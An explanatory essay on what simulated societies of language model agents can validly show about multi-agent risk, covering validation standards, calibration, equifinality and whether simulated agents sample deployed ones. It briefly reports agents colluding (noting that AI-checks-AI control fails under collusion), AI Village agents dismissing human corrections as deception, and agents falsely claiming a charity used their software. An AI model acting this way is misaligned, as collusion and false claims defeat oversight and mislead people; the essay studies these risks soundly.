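# What simulated societies of language model agents can validly reveal about multi-agent risk

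## What are simulated societies of language model agents, and why are they used to study risk?

A simulated society of language model agents is a computer experiment in which several AI agents interact over time in an environment that researchers have built. The environment can be a market with a few sellers, a village inside a video game, or an office with a shared chat channel. Researchers record what the group does, for example whether the sellers' prices rise together or whether the villagers obey a tax law. In early experiments, researchers mostly tried to imitate human communities. They now also use simulated societies to anticipate what could go wrong once companies and individuals let large numbers of AI agents deal with one another.

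A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a three-step loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through a tool, and observes the outcome before planning again. The scaffold, in the broad sense, is everything around the model that makes this possible: the prompts, the memory, the tools and the program that runs the loop. Reid and colleagues call the loop's software the "harness" and use "scaffold" only for tools and memory, while the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for all of it.

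The AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and each have a virtual computer, illustrates how much the scaffold does. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a typical session. The agent receives a prompt containing its identity, tools, current goal, recent chat and memory file. It then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions it has to decide what to add to the memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Changing only the rule for summarising could change how the agent behaves, even if the model stayed the same.

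To make a society out of agents, researchers add an environment, rules about which actions are possible and what they lead to, and a way for agents to affect one another. Reid and colleagues point out that even copies of the same agent count as separate agents, since each has its own context. A run is one execution of the simulation from start to finish. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a small early difference can grow as agents respond to one another, so two runs from the same starting point may end differently. A single run can show that an outcome is possible in that simulation, but researchers need repeated runs to estimate how often it happens.

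### From scripted agents to language models

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. In agent-based modelling, the researcher writes a rule for each simulated individual (a trader might sell whenever the price has fallen two days in a row), lets many of them interact, and observes the resulting pattern. Game designers scripted their characters in a similar way. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative Agents* that nobody can write enough rules by hand to cover everything that might happen in an open world, so they used a language model instead.

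"Generative Agents" describes a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, each given a paragraph of biography and a scaffold with three main parts. A memory stream logged the agent's experiences in ordinary sentences, and a retrieval step picked out the entries that were recent, important and relevant to the moment. Reflection drew broader conclusions from those entries, and planning turned the conclusions into a schedule for the day. The researchers then planted the news that Isabella wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party and that Sam was running for mayor. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. Five of the twelve agents invited to the party came.

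Park and colleagues wanted to create believable characters, so they tested believability. They asked 100 people to rank answers to interview questions, and the full scaffold's answers ranked above those from stripped-down versions and from crowdworkers playing the same characters. Believability is a sensible goal for a game, but it doesn't measure how fast news travels in a real town. The agents were also oddly agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, even ones that didn't suit her. Park and colleagues attributed this to the training that makes chatbots polite and cooperative.

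Later the same year, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library for building such simulations. Its main idea comes from tabletop role-playing games. An agent states in plain English what it wants to do, and another agent, called the Game Master, decides whether the action is possible, works out its effects and tells the others what they can see. In a simulated economy, for example, the Game Master can keep track of each agent's money and stop it from overspending. The language model therefore simulates much of the environment as well as the agents. Vezhnevets and colleagues thought that results from such models would carry over to human life under some conditions, but that nobody had yet identified them. They called doing so the field's highest priority.

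*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, was mainly a step up in scale, with between ten and more than a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, 25 agents lived under a law that required them to pay about 20% of their goods in tax, while three other agents campaigned for or against taxation. Halfway through, the agents voted on amendments. In a run with anti-tax campaigners, the legal rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and the average payment fell to 9%. When Altera froze the law, payments did not change, whatever the campaigners said. This suggests that payments fell because the written law changed, not because of the campaigning alone.

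The project's best-known result is weaker. Altera put 20 priests of a parody religion, Pastafarianism, among 500 agents and reported that the number of converts climbed steadily for two hours. It counted an agent as a convert once the agent said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that used either term to mock the priests would have counted too. Converts kept that status permanently, so the total could never fall. The result also comes from a single run. Altera itself noted a deeper limit, which is that its models had learned from human writing, so their societies cannot show how something like democracy would arise from nothing.

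The platforms of 2026 are often designed for repeated runs. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes repeated simulations of 50 agents, each of which has a fixed persona and writes its own memory. The agents talk through a public feed, direct messages and group workspaces. The software saves each agent's complete state, so researchers can question a copy without disturbing the original. *The Energy Society* (2026) puts agents under pressure to survive and examines whether they cooperate. Simulating a society is also a case study in the textbook that van Duijn and colleagues wrote for a graduate course.

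### Games, jobs and open worlds

Most of these simulations are one of three kinds. In a game with fixed payoffs, researchers set the payoff for every combination of choices in advance. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) had nine openly downloadable models play a repeated cooperation game on networks and compared them with people who had played the same game. In a shared work task, the agents have a job to do, such as the food deliveries they cooperate and compete over in *SimWorld*. An open-ended world, such as Smallville, has no payoffs and no set end point.

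The kinds of simulation differ in what researchers can measure. In a game, cooperation is a move they can count. They can also check whether a delivery arrived. In an open world, they have to decide what counts as a friendship or a conversion, and the Pastafarian count shows how much the result can depend on that decision. However, open worlds may reveal behavior that nobody thought to list as a possible move.

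The AI Village fits awkwardly into this scheme. Its agents have assigned goals, but they can also use email and the web, and some of what they write reaches real people. Kozobarich compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

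Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two models trained on different driving rules. One had learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were from the now outdated GPT-3.5 generation, and Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as agents get better at communicating.

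Conflict, in their sense, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one of them could have done better without making another worse off. This includes overfishing a lake as well as fighting a war. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

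Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want, as when sellers jointly keep prices high at their customers' expense. It also matters for AI safety because several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system checking another's work, which fails if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may both get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' own goals lead them towards these outcomes.

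### The prisoner's dilemma

One small game contains both of these problems, and researchers use it constantly to test language model agents. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), for example, takes it as a test case. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. With the usual payoffs they score as follows, A's points first:

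| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A scores higher by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So two players who each maximize their own score both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

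Repeating the game changes the calculation because players can punish betrayal. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects ever after, and let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) on average over the whole game. Defecting at once earns 5 points and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) on average. Against this partner, cooperating therefore earns more when δ is above 1/2, meaning the game is more likely to continue than to stop. This no longer holds if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the final round, so self-interested players defect there. They then have no future cooperation to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An experimenter who tells the agents how many rounds they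 will play can therefore change their incentives to cooperate.

Two players stuck at 1 point each are in conflict, in Hammond and colleagues' terms. But if the players are two shops and cooperating means charging a high price, the outcome with 3 points each is collusion, and customers pay more. Whether a high rate of cooperation in such a game is good depends on who else it affects, which the score table doesn't show.

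### Why test the group, and why in a simulation?

Developers mostly test their systems one at a time, which can miss problems that arise when systems interact. In the driving experiment, each model followed the rule it had learned, and the problem came from pairing them. Small errors can also add up along a chain. When Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions that a reader model could still answer correctly fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Groups can also entrench a mistake. Agents in the AI Village once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, and when humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction for an attempt to deceive them.

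Reid and colleagues conclude that such failures do not break down into the failures of individual agents. But they also say that many group failures start with a fault in a single agent, which the group then spreads or amplifies. Testing that agent alone might well have caught the invented document, but it would have been much less likely to reveal that the group would side with its own records against its supervisors.

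One reason researchers simulate groups of agents is that there are few deployed groups to study. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent assigns pieces of work to others. Researchers who want to know how thousands of purchasing agents will negotiate therefore have to simulate them.

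Researchers also use simulations for safety. During a campaign against poverty, agents in the AI Village told prospective partners that a well-known charity was using their software to check more than 100 million people, when the charity had only sent a polite rejection. In a sealed simulation, no real person would have read the claim. Researchers can also restart a simulation with one thing changed, as Altera did when it froze the tax law, which they can't do with a real market.

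Cost is a less clear-cut reason to use simulations. Simulated participants are easier to obtain than real companies, but simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars and took several days. Hammond and colleagues consider large populations of the most advanced agents too expensive to simulate, and suggest training smaller models to stand in for them. Each saving of this kind makes the simulation less like the system it is supposed to represent.

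They nevertheless recommend more open-ended simulations, along with studies of how well simulations match real deployments. The lake example shows why those studies are needed. Agents in GovSim often fished the lake empty, but a company that hands a real shared resource to AI agents will probably use a newer model with different instructions. Real money will be at stake, and a human may be able to step in. These differences make it unclear what the simulated result implies about the company's agents.

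## What do agent-based modellers require before they trust a simulation?

Agent-based modellers had to work out when a simulated society is a guide to a real one long before they could use language models as agents. Their simulated people followed short rules, which critics complained the modellers had often made up. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review of simulations with language model agents, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) describe how this complaint held the method back after 2010. As digital records of human behaviour became plentiful, journals began to expect models that matched them, and many modellers could not produce one. The standards from that debate also apply to language model agents, although some have become harder to meet.

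### Verification, validation and purpose

Verifying a simulation means checking that the program does what its makers intended, and validating it means checking that it bears on the target, the real system they want to learn about. Suppose a programmer wants the fish in a simulated lake to double every month, but the program fails verification because a coding error makes them triple. If the code doubles the fish correctly but no real lake recovers that fast, the program passes verification and fails validation. Bugs are a significant concern because, according to Larooij and Törnberg, researchers who tried to replicate older agent-based models almost never succeeded, and some published findings turned out to come from software errors.

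No simulation reproduces everything about its target, so modellers validate each one for a particular purpose. A forester who wants to estimate timber yields and one who wants to protect rare beetles will build different models of the same forest, and neither model is wrong for omitting details that only the other forester needs. Modellers call a simulation operationally valid if its output is accurate enough for its intended use under the intended conditions. Philosophers of science call this adequacy for purpose.

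The evidence modellers require depends on the simulation's purpose. A predictive model must correctly predict data that its builders did not have when they built it, but it need not work the way the target does. For example, physicists could calculate how a heated gas expands before they could explain the expansion by the motion of molecules. An explanatory model needs mechanisms that plausibly exist in the target, and its result must not depend on incidental details of the set-up. A theorist who explores a model makes claims only about the model itself, but has to try many settings before saying how it generally behaves. One clear example is enough for an illustration, but it cannot show how often the illustrated behaviour occurs.

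A simulation that serves one purpose may fail at another, so modellers have to justify it separately for each. People can easily change the purpose without noticing. For example, a researcher might simulate a lake to illustrate how greed can deplete it, and a reader might then quote the share of runs that ended in collapse as if it were a forecast.

### Face validity

The quickest check is to show the simulation to people who know the target and ask whether it looks right. A simulation that looks right to them has face validity. A fishery manager might notice within minutes that the simulated boats go out in every storm, which a statistical test would miss unless somebody had thought to include the weather. Face validity is useful early on, and sometimes it is the only check available because nobody has measured the target.

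Its weakness is that people can only judge what they see. The judges in the Smallville experiment read interview answers, and a believable answer about an agent's plans for the day doesn't show that the agent would act like a person if it ran out of money. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that a language model can stay in character and give sensible reasons even when the wrong process produces its decisions. They add that researchers often present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, which makes it easy to overlook runs that went differently.

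Language models are also unusually good at passing this kind of inspection. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) cites a three-party Turing test in which judges trying to tell a person from a machine took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Because they picked the machine more often than the real person, the cues they used were not a reliable sign of being human. Statistical comparisons are harder to pass. Larooij and Törnberg report that when researchers compare messages systematically, those from agents are wordier, politer and more articulate than human ones, even where readers can't tell the two apart.

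### Calibration and held-out data

Most simulations contain numbers that nobody can read directly off the world, such as how readily a shopkeeper copies a rival's discount. These are the simulation's parameters. Calibration means choosing them so that the simulation matches measurements of the target. The modeller picks some statistics to match, runs the simulation many times at each candidate setting, and keeps the setting that comes closest. A common way to measure closeness is

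D(θ) = Σₖ wₖ (sₖ(θ) − oₖ)²

Here θ is the parameter setting, sₖ(θ) is the average of statistic k over the runs at that setting, oₖ is the value observed in the target, and wₖ is the weight the modeller gives to that statistic. The best setting has the smallest D.

Suppose a simulated market has one parameter, the chance that a seller matches a rival's price cut. In the real market, the average price is 12 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary, is 2. The simulation produces an average of 13 and a standard deviation of 2 when the chance is 30%, and an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 when it is 60%. The modeller squares each statistic's difference from the real value, multiplies it by a weight, and chooses the setting with the smaller total. If both weights are 1, the totals are 1 and 4, so the modeller chooses 30%. If the average has a weight of 5, the totals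 are 5 and 4, so the modeller chooses 60%. The same data can therefore support either setting, depending on how important the modeller considers each statistic.

A model with enough parameters can match almost any data set. If it matches the chance features of one data set, it may fail on the next, a problem modellers call overfitting. They usually guard against this by calibrating the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest, known as the held-out data.

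Testing a model on held-out data works only if the modeller runs the test once. Someone who sees the test fail can adjust the model and try again, and after enough attempts the model will fit the held-out data too. Journals also prefer to publish successes. Economists who retested published forecasting models on data that had arrived since publication found a high failure rate. Predictive validity, the more demanding test, requires the simulation to match observations that nobody used to build it.

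Language models make both calibration and testing harder. Nearly all the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed used a ready-made model without further training, so calibration consisted of rewording the prompts, generally to make the agents look more realistic. Testing is harder because the model's training data may include the data held out for the test. A model trained on the social science literature may reproduce a published finding it has memorized, and researchers may then mistake this for a result of the agents' interactions.

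### Several mechanisms for one pattern

Even if a simulation fits the data perfectly, we may still not know the cause. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road raise their prices together. They may be colluding tacitly, they may pay the same wholesale price, or one may be copying the other. A modeller could simulate each explanation and calibrate all three simulations until they matched the recorded prices exactly. This is called equifinality. Different mechanisms lead to the same overall pattern, so we can't use the pattern alone to work out which one produced it.

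Ecologists developed a partial remedy called pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller requires the simulation to reproduce several patterns at once, usually three to five, rather than fit one closely. The patterns should preferably be at different levels, such as individual behaviour and the total population. If the wholesale price explains the petrol stations' prices, both should fall when it falls. If the stations are colluding, a secret discount by one should provoke the other to retaliate. Each further pattern rules out some of the mechanisms that reproduced the earlier ones. If one wrong mechanism in ten reproduces any given pattern, and the patterns are independent, only one in a thousand reproduces three. Real patterns usually overlap, so the gain is smaller.

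The economist Robert Axtell wanted his model of how people form companies to reproduce three facts about American firms, which Epstein (1999) lists in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*. There are many small firms and a few enormous ones, growth rates follow a particular sharply peaked distribution, and growth varies less among large firms than among small ones, by a measured amount. A modeller could probably find many rules that produce the first fact, but far fewer that produce all three.

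Which patterns a simulation reproduces matters as much as how many. Larooij and Törnberg describe how Orlando and colleagues validated a simulated social network by checking for the friendship paradox, the observation that most people have fewer friends than their friends do. But a closely related pattern is mathematically guaranteed in any network where some people have more friends than others. Popular people appear on more lists of friends, so the people on those lists have more friends on average than people in general. Almost any rule for making friends would therefore have passed such a test.

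### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Epstein wanted to change what social scientists accept as an explanation. An economist might prove that a certain set of prices is an equilibrium, meaning that once the market is there, nobody has a reason to move. Epstein objected that this may explain why the prices stay where they are, but not how traders who see only their own corner of the market ever got there. To explain that, he argued, a researcher has to place varied agents in an environment, give them simple local rules, and show that the pattern appears. His motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In logical notation, with G for "someone has generated it" and E for "someone has explained it", this is

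∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

The formula means that if nobody has generated a pattern, nobody has explained it. It does not imply that whoever has generated a pattern has explained it. Epstein said this himself and called a successful simulation only a candidate explanation. His example was a mathematical procedure that draws a very convincing fern. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, and no plant grows in that order. If two sets of rules produce the same pattern equally well, he wrote, researchers have to find out which is more realistic, perhaps through experiments with people.

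Epstein's main empirical example was the Artificial Anasazi, a model of the people who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona between 800 and 1300 and then disappeared. The researchers reconstructed rainfall, groundwater and potential maize harvests for each hectare and year. They placed simulated households where real ones had been in 800 and gave them rules for choosing homes and fields. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and dropped steeply around 1300, but it was generally too large, and some households always remained. He took this as a hint that the valley could still have supported people, and that something other than the environment had made the last of them leave.

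Grüne-Yanoff's *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* uses the same model to argue the opposite. He holds that artificial societies often cannot give full explanations, because nobody has validated them or because nobody could. At most they offer potential explanations. He thinks even these show only how the parts of a system could work together to produce the pattern, not a possible history of what caused it.

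Epstein and Grüne-Yanoff disagree less than they seem to, since Epstein claims only to offer a candidate explanation. They differ more over what further work can achieve. Epstein expected researchers to choose between rival rules by observation, but nobody can test in a laboratory how households chose their fields seven centuries ago. Grüne-Yanoff's objection is therefore strongest where nobody can check the rules separately. It doesn't apply when modellers use a simulation to rule out an explanation. If simulated households that respond only to their environment never abandon the valley, then the environment as the modellers represented it cannot by itself explain the abandonment, which is useful to know even if the true cause remains unknown.

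More than two decades later, in *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein reversed the procedure. The researcher specifies the pattern and some basic components of rules, and a computer evolves agents that generate the pattern. This could make it easier to find rival sets of rules that produce the same pattern, but researchers still have to choose between them.

Language model agents are hard to fit into Epstein's approach of explaining a social pattern by growing it in a simulation, because that approach calls for simple rules that the researcher can state. When a custom appears among these agents, the researcher has grown it, but the rule that produced it is whatever a network with billions of parameters does with a particular prompt, and citing that rule does not explain much.

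### Axelrod's norms game

A simple model can mislead even when its author has written down every rule. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a very influential simulation of how a group might come to enforce a norm. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt it from his description and ran it for much longer than the computers of his time allowed.

The game has 20 agents, each with two traits that each take one of eight values from 0 to 1. Boldness is an agent's readiness to break the norm, and vengefulness is its readiness to punish others who do. When an agent gets an opportunity to defect, the program draws a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the chance that each other agent would see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than S. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Every agent that sees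 the defection punishes the defector with a probability equal to its vengefulness. For each punishment, the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

After each agent has had four such opportunities, the agents reproduce. Those that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Each trait is stored as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent reproduces.

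An agent's reproduction depends on its score relative to the others. Suppose everyone punishes every defection they see, and each of the 19 other agents has a chance S of seeing a given defection. Defecting puts an agent 4 points ahead, because it gains 3 while each of the others loses 1. It can then expect to lose 171S points (19 × S punishments at 9 points each), while each of the others can expect to lose 2S for punishing it. Defecting therefore raises its relative score only if 4 is greater than 169S, so S must be below 4/169, or about 2.4%. As a result, defection is very rare in a fully vengeful population.

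But punishing lowers an agent's own score, so agents that leave it to others do better. Vengefulness declines, bold agents go unpunished more often, and the norm collapses. Axelrod drew this conclusion from five runs of 100 generations, although those runs had ended in three quite different ways. Galan and Izquierdo carried out 1,000 runs of up to a million generations and found that he was right.

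His next idea was the metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. An agent that sees a defection and ignores it can now itself lose 9 points to anyone who notices, at a cost of 2 to that agent. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo again ran the model up to 1,000 times per setting, and this time the conclusion did not hold up:

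| Version of the metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, after 100 generations | Almost always in force |
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Usually collapsed |
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | Collapsed much sooner, and recovered less |
| Cost and penalty for not punishing cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly |
| Random pairs compete to reproduce | Collapsed quickly |
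| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | In force in almost all runs |

The long-run collapse begins once agents have become so timid that they defect only when hardly anyone can see them. An agent that sees such a defection and lets it pass is equally unlikely to be noticed, so lenient agents are no longer punished for it. Vengefulness then drifts down until bold agents can thrive. This also explains the last row of the table. A bigger reward tempts agents to defect more openly, which gives others more chances to catch those who don't punish, so vengefulness stays high.

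Galan and Izquierdo also showed mathematically that the share of time the model spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it started, because mutation can turn any state of the group into any other. With eight levels for each trait, there are 64 possible strategies and so 64²⁰ possible states.

Galan and Izquierdo defend looking at the millionth generation of a fixed model because the model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, and because the claim that metanorms prevent a collapse, rather than delay it, is about the long run. Even if real societies change too much for such a long run to mean anything, that wouldn't affect the results for smaller penalties, where the norm collapsed quickly. Galan and Izquierdo consider those penalties more realistic, because people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at someone else for not grumbling.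 Under Axelrod's settings, an agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

These problems arose because Axelrod had tested only one of the many programs that fit his informal idea that successful strategies spread. Verification would not have caught them, since the rebuilt program gave his result after 100 generations, and finding them required no data from a real society. Galan and Izquierdo advise modellers to run a simulation many times and for long enough, explore its parameters, support it with mathematics where possible, and remember that the conclusions apply to the program rather than to the idea behind it.

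### How language model simulations measure up

Larooij and Törnberg examined how far language model simulations meet such standards. They searched the Scopus database in March 2025, found 209 papers, and followed up the reference lists of those they kept. They included only studies that had several language model agents influencing one another and explicitly aimed to reproduce human social behaviour. This left 35 papers, including those on Smallville and Project Sid. One person then classified how each study had validated its simulation.

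Subjective validation was the only kind in 15 of the 35 studies and the main kind in 22. For example, people judged whether the agents seemed believable, or researchers noted that the results resembled a familiar social pattern. Some researchers had a language model do the judging, which is inexpensive but circular, and models tend to favour their own output. About half of the studies did include an objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress over older agent-based models. But the comparison often didn't test what the simulation was meant to study. For example, if a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm changes what people share, checking that its posts resemble real ones in style does little to validate it.

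They also found that most of the studies relied on a single run, though they give no exact number. Cost is part of the reason. In their example, 100 agents interact ten times at each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, with short messages, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, about as many as Galan and Izquierdo used for a single line on a graph. Those runs would cost about $5,000 with the cheapest model or $100,000 with the more capable one.

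Only one person classified the papers in the review, so nobody could check how consistent the judgements were. The review also predates the 2026 platforms, which use repeated runs. It excludes simulations in which the agents mainly carry out tasks, so its counts don't show how carefully researchers validate those.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares its agents with human players, a stricter test than most agents face. Each player had a place on a network and played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours at once. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. One network was a regular grid of 625 players with about four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the connections changed at random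 every round. The agents saw the two moves as "green" and "brown", which made them less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

The nine models cooperated at very different rates. For the main comparison, the researchers chose a version of Llama 4, whose cooperation on the grid came closest to that of the human players. As among humans, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, and it made little difference which of the two fixed networks the agents played on. The researchers then calculated how often each individual had cooperated over the whole game:

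| Network | People: average (standard deviation) | Agents: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Uneven network | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

People varied widely in how often they cooperated, while the agents mostly clustered around their average. The agents' spread was close to the human one only on the fixed uneven network. Agents running on Qwen3, the model with the second-best match, were also too similar to one another, as were the Llama agents when the researchers varied how randomly the model chose its words.

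The agents also followed different rules from people. A person's chance of cooperating changed steadily with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and also depended on whether that person had just cooperated. The agents often reacted more sharply. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, cooperation on the fixed networks fluctuated more as it did among people, but the rules still did not match.

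This is equifinality, since similar curves came from different behaviour. The match in the curves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the best of nine models by its fit on the grid, so the grid can't serve as held-out data. The other three conditions are a fairer test, and the averages there were off by 4 to 9 percentage points. None of the nine models was near the 2026 frontier, and a newer one might do better.

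The simulation may be good enough for a rough forecast of average cooperation in a very similar game. But what happens when a few stubborn defectors join the network depends on how each player reacts to its neighbours, and the agents got those reactions wrong.

### Can a simple model do without data?

Some modellers would say that all this asks too much. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, one of the best-known agent-based models, isn't fitted to any data. Members of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if everyone is content with less than a third of their neighbours being from their own group, the two groups end up in sharply separate areas. This one counterexample is enough to disprove the assumption that strong segregation requires strong prejudice, but it doesn't show what divided any actual city. Larooij and Törnberg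 note that the model leaves out structural racism and redlining (denying mortgages to whole neighbourhoods), which are among the leading explanations for real segregation.

Researchers who study AI risk can use the same defence. If agents in a simulated market begin to collude without being told to, then collusion without instructions is possible, at least for that model with that scaffold. This claim needs no calibration. But readers can also follow every step of a simple model and see why it produces its result, which they can't do with language model agents. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that simulations built on these agents risk being too opaque to work as thought experiments and too poorly validated to count as evidence about the world. They suggest using such simulations to try out ideas at an early stage. Taillandier and colleagues see a place for language model agents in training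 games and other interactive simulations, and are more worried about using them to explain or predict.

Exploratory work also needs checks. Axelrod did not fit his model to any real society, but his conclusion still failed when others changed the settings. Simulations with language models have more settings to change, including the wording of the prompts.

Exploration is also a poor way to rule out a behaviour. Agents in a simulated market might still start a price war after a hundred runs without one. Taillandier and colleagues warn that because developers train models to be helpful and harmless, the models may refuse to act out conflict that would be realistic among people. A researcher who uses them to simulate a human community could therefore badly underestimate the danger. But the models' restraint may be realistic if the researcher is studying AI agents with the same training.

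## Are simulated agents models of deployed agents or samples of them?

Researchers use simulated societies of language model agents to study human society, with the agents standing in for people, and to study the AI agents that companies and individuals deploy. In the second case, the simulated agents may run on the same model the researcher wants to learn about. A result that is a flaw in one kind of study can be a finding in the other.

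Li and Tao criticize only the use of agents as proxies for people. For that use, any relevant difference between agents and people counts against the simulation. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, for example, the agents' cooperation rates varied less than people's, which is a flaw if the agents are meant to model people. But for a researcher who wants to know how a network of Llama 4 agents would play, this smaller variation shows how those agents behaved, and the human data only provide a comparison.

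Some simulations represent both AI agents and people. In a simulation of a shop where AI agents sell to human customers, the sellers can run on a deployed model, but the customers are stand-ins for people. If real customers would leave sooner than the simulated ones, the sellers are responding to unrealistic customer behavior. The researcher therefore has to check the simulated customers against human data, even though the question is about the sellers.

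### The case for treating them as samples

A researcher who simulates a group of deployed agents can use the agents themselves, whereas an engineer who simulates a bridge has to rely on equations that may describe steel incorrectly. The probabilities of a language model's possible answers depend on its parameters, the text or images it receives, and the settings that control how randomly it chooses. If these are the same in a laboratory as in a bank, the probabilities are the same too, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Researchers can't match conditions this closely with human subjects, who bring different memories to every experiment and can't have them erased afterwards.

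In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe simulation as putting real agents in a virtual environment. They advise companies to configure those agents exactly as they will deploy them, because rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. Some experiments come close to this, such as one in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where three copies of a Claude model worked in Claude Code, the company's commercial coding tool. Anthropic based the test on behavior it had seen in real use.

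This is a strong argument that the researcher has sampled the agents, but it doesn't show that the researcher has sampled their circumstances. A tyre maker that tests its own tyres only on dry roads learns little about how they brake in the rain. The guarantee of equal probabilities also requires identical input. After a few steps, much of what an agent reads comes from its tools and from other agents, so a difference anywhere in the environment can change its behavior.

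### What may still differ

| Condition | Typical simulation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One version throughout | Developers release new versions, and some customers choose their own |
| Scaffold | The researchers' own code | Mostly closed commercial products |
| Instructions | A prompt written for the experiment | Private company prompts and users' requests |
| Tools | A short list of moves | Files, web browsers, customer databases |
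| Other agents | Often copies of one model | Often an unknown mixture |
| Incentives | Points or simulated money | Real gains and losses for the agent's owner |
| Duration | Fixed in advance | From seconds to an open-ended period |
| Human intervention | Usually none | Approvals, interruptions, shutdowns |
| Legal consequences | None | Possible lawsuits and fines for the owner |

Results can depend heavily on the model version. Anthropic gave groups of agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Two newer models merged most of theirs, largely because the agents stayed out of one another's files. Sonnet 5 managed to share files and merge its changes. A researcher who had tested only the older pair would have reached the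 wrong conclusion about Sonnet 5. Anthropic also tried three prompts, including one that made a single agent chief executive, but these made little difference. A researcher can't tell from the table alone which differences will matter.

Outsiders often can't copy a deployed agent's scaffold. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents publicly available at the end of 2025, and 23 of them were fully closed products. Only four had published safety documentation about the agent itself, rather than just the underlying model. A researcher who writes a new scaffold for the model behind one of these closed products has therefore sampled the model but only approximated the agent.

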